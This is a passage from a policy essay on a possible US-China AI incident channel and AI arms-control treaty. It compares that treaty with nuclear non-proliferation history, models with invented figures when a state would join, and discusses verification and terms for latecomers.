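Bessent later added ways of assessing advanced models before deployment and keeping humans in charge of them to the list of topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it also has no means of verification.

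An alert channel between two countries for AI accidents is roughly comparable to the step Argentina and Brazil took around 1980, when their military governments agreed to exchange information. Inspections came eleven years later. The channel is also modest because it works only if the country that has had the accident decides to use it. The next step might resemble the Argentine and Brazilian presidents' visits to each other's enrichment plants. Countries with an alert channel could let each other's experts watch an agreed safety test on a model they had already released, which would reveal few secrets.

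Progress between the United States and China will probably be slower than it was between Argentina and Brazil. The South American countries had little fear of attack and wanted relief from pressure by the same foreign suppliers, while nobody has similar leverage over both the United States and China. Foreign ministries ran the South American nuclear talks, but trade officials run the AI talks, so either side could be tempted to use safety to bargain for better terms on tariffs. The one advantage is that these officials already meet often, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December.

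### The test applied to an AI leader

As a rough test, a state joins when the value of its rival's restraint, discounted for the chance of cheating, plus the standing it gains (p × R + S) is greater than the capability it gives up plus the burden of inspection (C + I). To see how these changes work together, suppose a treaty limits the most powerful models on both sides, and one of the two leaders is deciding whether to join.

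The numbers in the table are invented, on an arbitrary scale. In every row p is 0.5, S is 1 and I is 1.

| What the government believes | R | C | p × R + S | C + I | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is ahead and its systems are safe | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 | Stays out |
| Only its rival's systems are dangerous | 12 | 8 | 7 | 9 | Stays out |
| Only its own systems are dangerous | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Stays out |
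| Both sides' systems are dangerous | 12 | 4 | 7 | 5 | Joins |

A government that thinks it is ahead gains little from restraining a weaker rival (R) and gives up a valuable lead (C). If it starts to fear both sides' AI systems, R rises because the rival's restraint protects it from a disaster, and C falls because it no longer much wants the models it would give up. With these numbers, it joins an agreement only if both change. If it fears only its rival, it keeps racing, and if it fears only its own laboratories, it regulates them at home without an agreement.

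In the first row, raising the chance that a rival complies, p, to 1 brings the left side only to 5, against 9, so better inspections would not persuade this government. Standing would have to rise from 1 to more than 7 to do so. In the second row, inspections good enough to raise p above two-thirds would persuade the government to join. In the last row, the state joins only if p is above one-third, so a poorly verified treaty could still lose a very frightened government.

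Bessent's remarks about dangerous Chinese models put Washington closest to the second row. China's position is more mixed. A country that is behind gains more when the leader stops, but it may also fear that a limit would keep it in second place permanently, which raises C.

The weakest assumption is that C falls when a government becomes frightened. After the cryptographic findings, Washington might decide that it needs the strongest possible models in case China cheats, however little it trusts those models. C would then stay at 8, as in the second row, and the outcome would depend entirely on verification.

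### Where the comparison breaks down

The NPT defined nuclear-weapon states by a visible event, a nuclear explosion, before a cutoff date that had already passed when the treaty opened. AI models improve gradually, and no single event makes a country a frontier power. Drafters could set a threshold, such as the computing power used to train a model, but developers keep learning to do more with less, so a fixed figure would soon be out of date. If the cutoff date were in the future, countries would rush to qualify before it. France and China always knew the terms on which they could join. An AI holdout can't know what its status will be in five years, and may reasonably think it will be better if it keeps building.

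A trained model is also much easier to hide than a bomb. Uranium can only be in one place at a time, so inspectors in South Africa could compare what the plant had made with what was in the vault. A model is a file that can be copied, so inspectors who watch a government delete one can't tell from that whether other copies exist. Discoveries made with a model are even harder to control, because a scientist could, for example, remember a weakness in a cipher.

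Inspectors would have to concentrate on the hardware. They could count chips and check electricity use, much as the team in South Africa rebuilt the Y-Plant's output from its daily operating records. Anyone with a stolen model would also need a lot of chips to run it at scale. But electricity records show very little about a data centre's computing beyond the amount, and the data centre may be in another country.

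Time is the most serious difference. The five states joined 23 to 30 years after the NPT opened for signature. At that pace, a treaty opened in 2027 would get its first late members in 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. The researcher Ege Erdil is much more sceptical, but in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a 2026 debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, still gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. The two forecasts measure somewhat different things, but both fall well before 2050.

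The nuclear record is less discouraging if one separates the time governments took to decide from the time they then took to act. China acceded seven months after Li Peng announced the decision, and France fourteen months after Mitterrand did. South Africa acceded twenty-two months after de Klerk's instructions to his officials, and dismantled six bombs in that time. Argentina and Brazil signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA about a year after they decided to seek one, but it came into force more than two years later. A similar pace would be fast enough for Erdil's forecast but probably too slow for the other forecast.

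### Writing a treaty for latecomers

Drafters can shorten the months between a state's decision to join an agreement and its entry, though they can't arrange the change of government or frightening accident that might prompt that decision.

An AI treaty should allow any state to join at any time, as the NPT did and the Council of Europe's AI convention did not. The NPT also had depositaries in both Cold War camps, so a government could choose where to submit its accession papers. An AI treaty could name both Washington and Beijing as depositaries, or use the United Nations.

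The agreement should also specify what a latecomer must do, in terms that others can check. The simplest arrangement is a single set of duties that increase with the amount of computing power a country's developers control, regardless of when the country joins. This would avoid the old complaint that the Non-Proliferation Treaty creates two classes of state. If drafters insist on letting existing developers keep models that others may not build, they should at least choose a cutoff date that has already passed, so that nobody can rush to meet it.

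A state that joins late will probably have something to hide. South Africa hid its past nuclear weapons programme partly because it feared punishment, and destroyed the papers before admitting to it. An AI holdout might be hiding a military model, a stolen model or a serious accident. The treaty could let a new member declare these in confidence within a fixed period, without penalty, and treat anything left out as a breach. It should require the state to preserve its training and computing records from the day it announces it will join. Inspectors would also need rules for handling dangerous findings, since a full declaration of a cryptographic weakness would show them how to exploit it.

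If the United States and China ever begin to inspect each other, an AI treaty should also accept their arrangement as meeting most of its inspection requirements. Article III of the NPT similarly lets states conclude safeguards agreements together with other states, which suited Argentina and Brazil because they already had a joint agreement. A world body would still need to reach its own conclusions, as the IAEA does alongside ABACC, the Argentine-Brazilian inspection agency.

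One objection to generous terms for latecomers is that they encourage states to join late. A government could build whatever it liked, declare it within the permitted period and join with a clean record. Nuclear history gives this objection some support. Brazil entered the missile and supplier groups on the basis of other commitments, and then saw no urgency in joining the NPT. India gained access to nuclear trade without joining.

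One way to bring in a holdout is to offer it the same terms as a founder, but never better ones. Members can forgive a state for a secret program without letting it keep what it built. South Africa escaped punishment for its bombs, but it had none left when it joined. Brazil's delay did little harm because inspectors were already in its plants. Members could also reserve some benefits for themselves, such as a vote on the treaty's limits at a conference with a fixed date, as in 1995.

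This answer works less well for AI. South Africa could give up its bombs, but a country that spends ten years outside an AI treaty keeps what its researchers have learned, whatever terms it accepts when it joins. The other way to make delay unattractive is to deny advanced chips to countries that stay out. That might work on China, but it would be much harder to use against the United States, which already decides which advanced chips China may buy.
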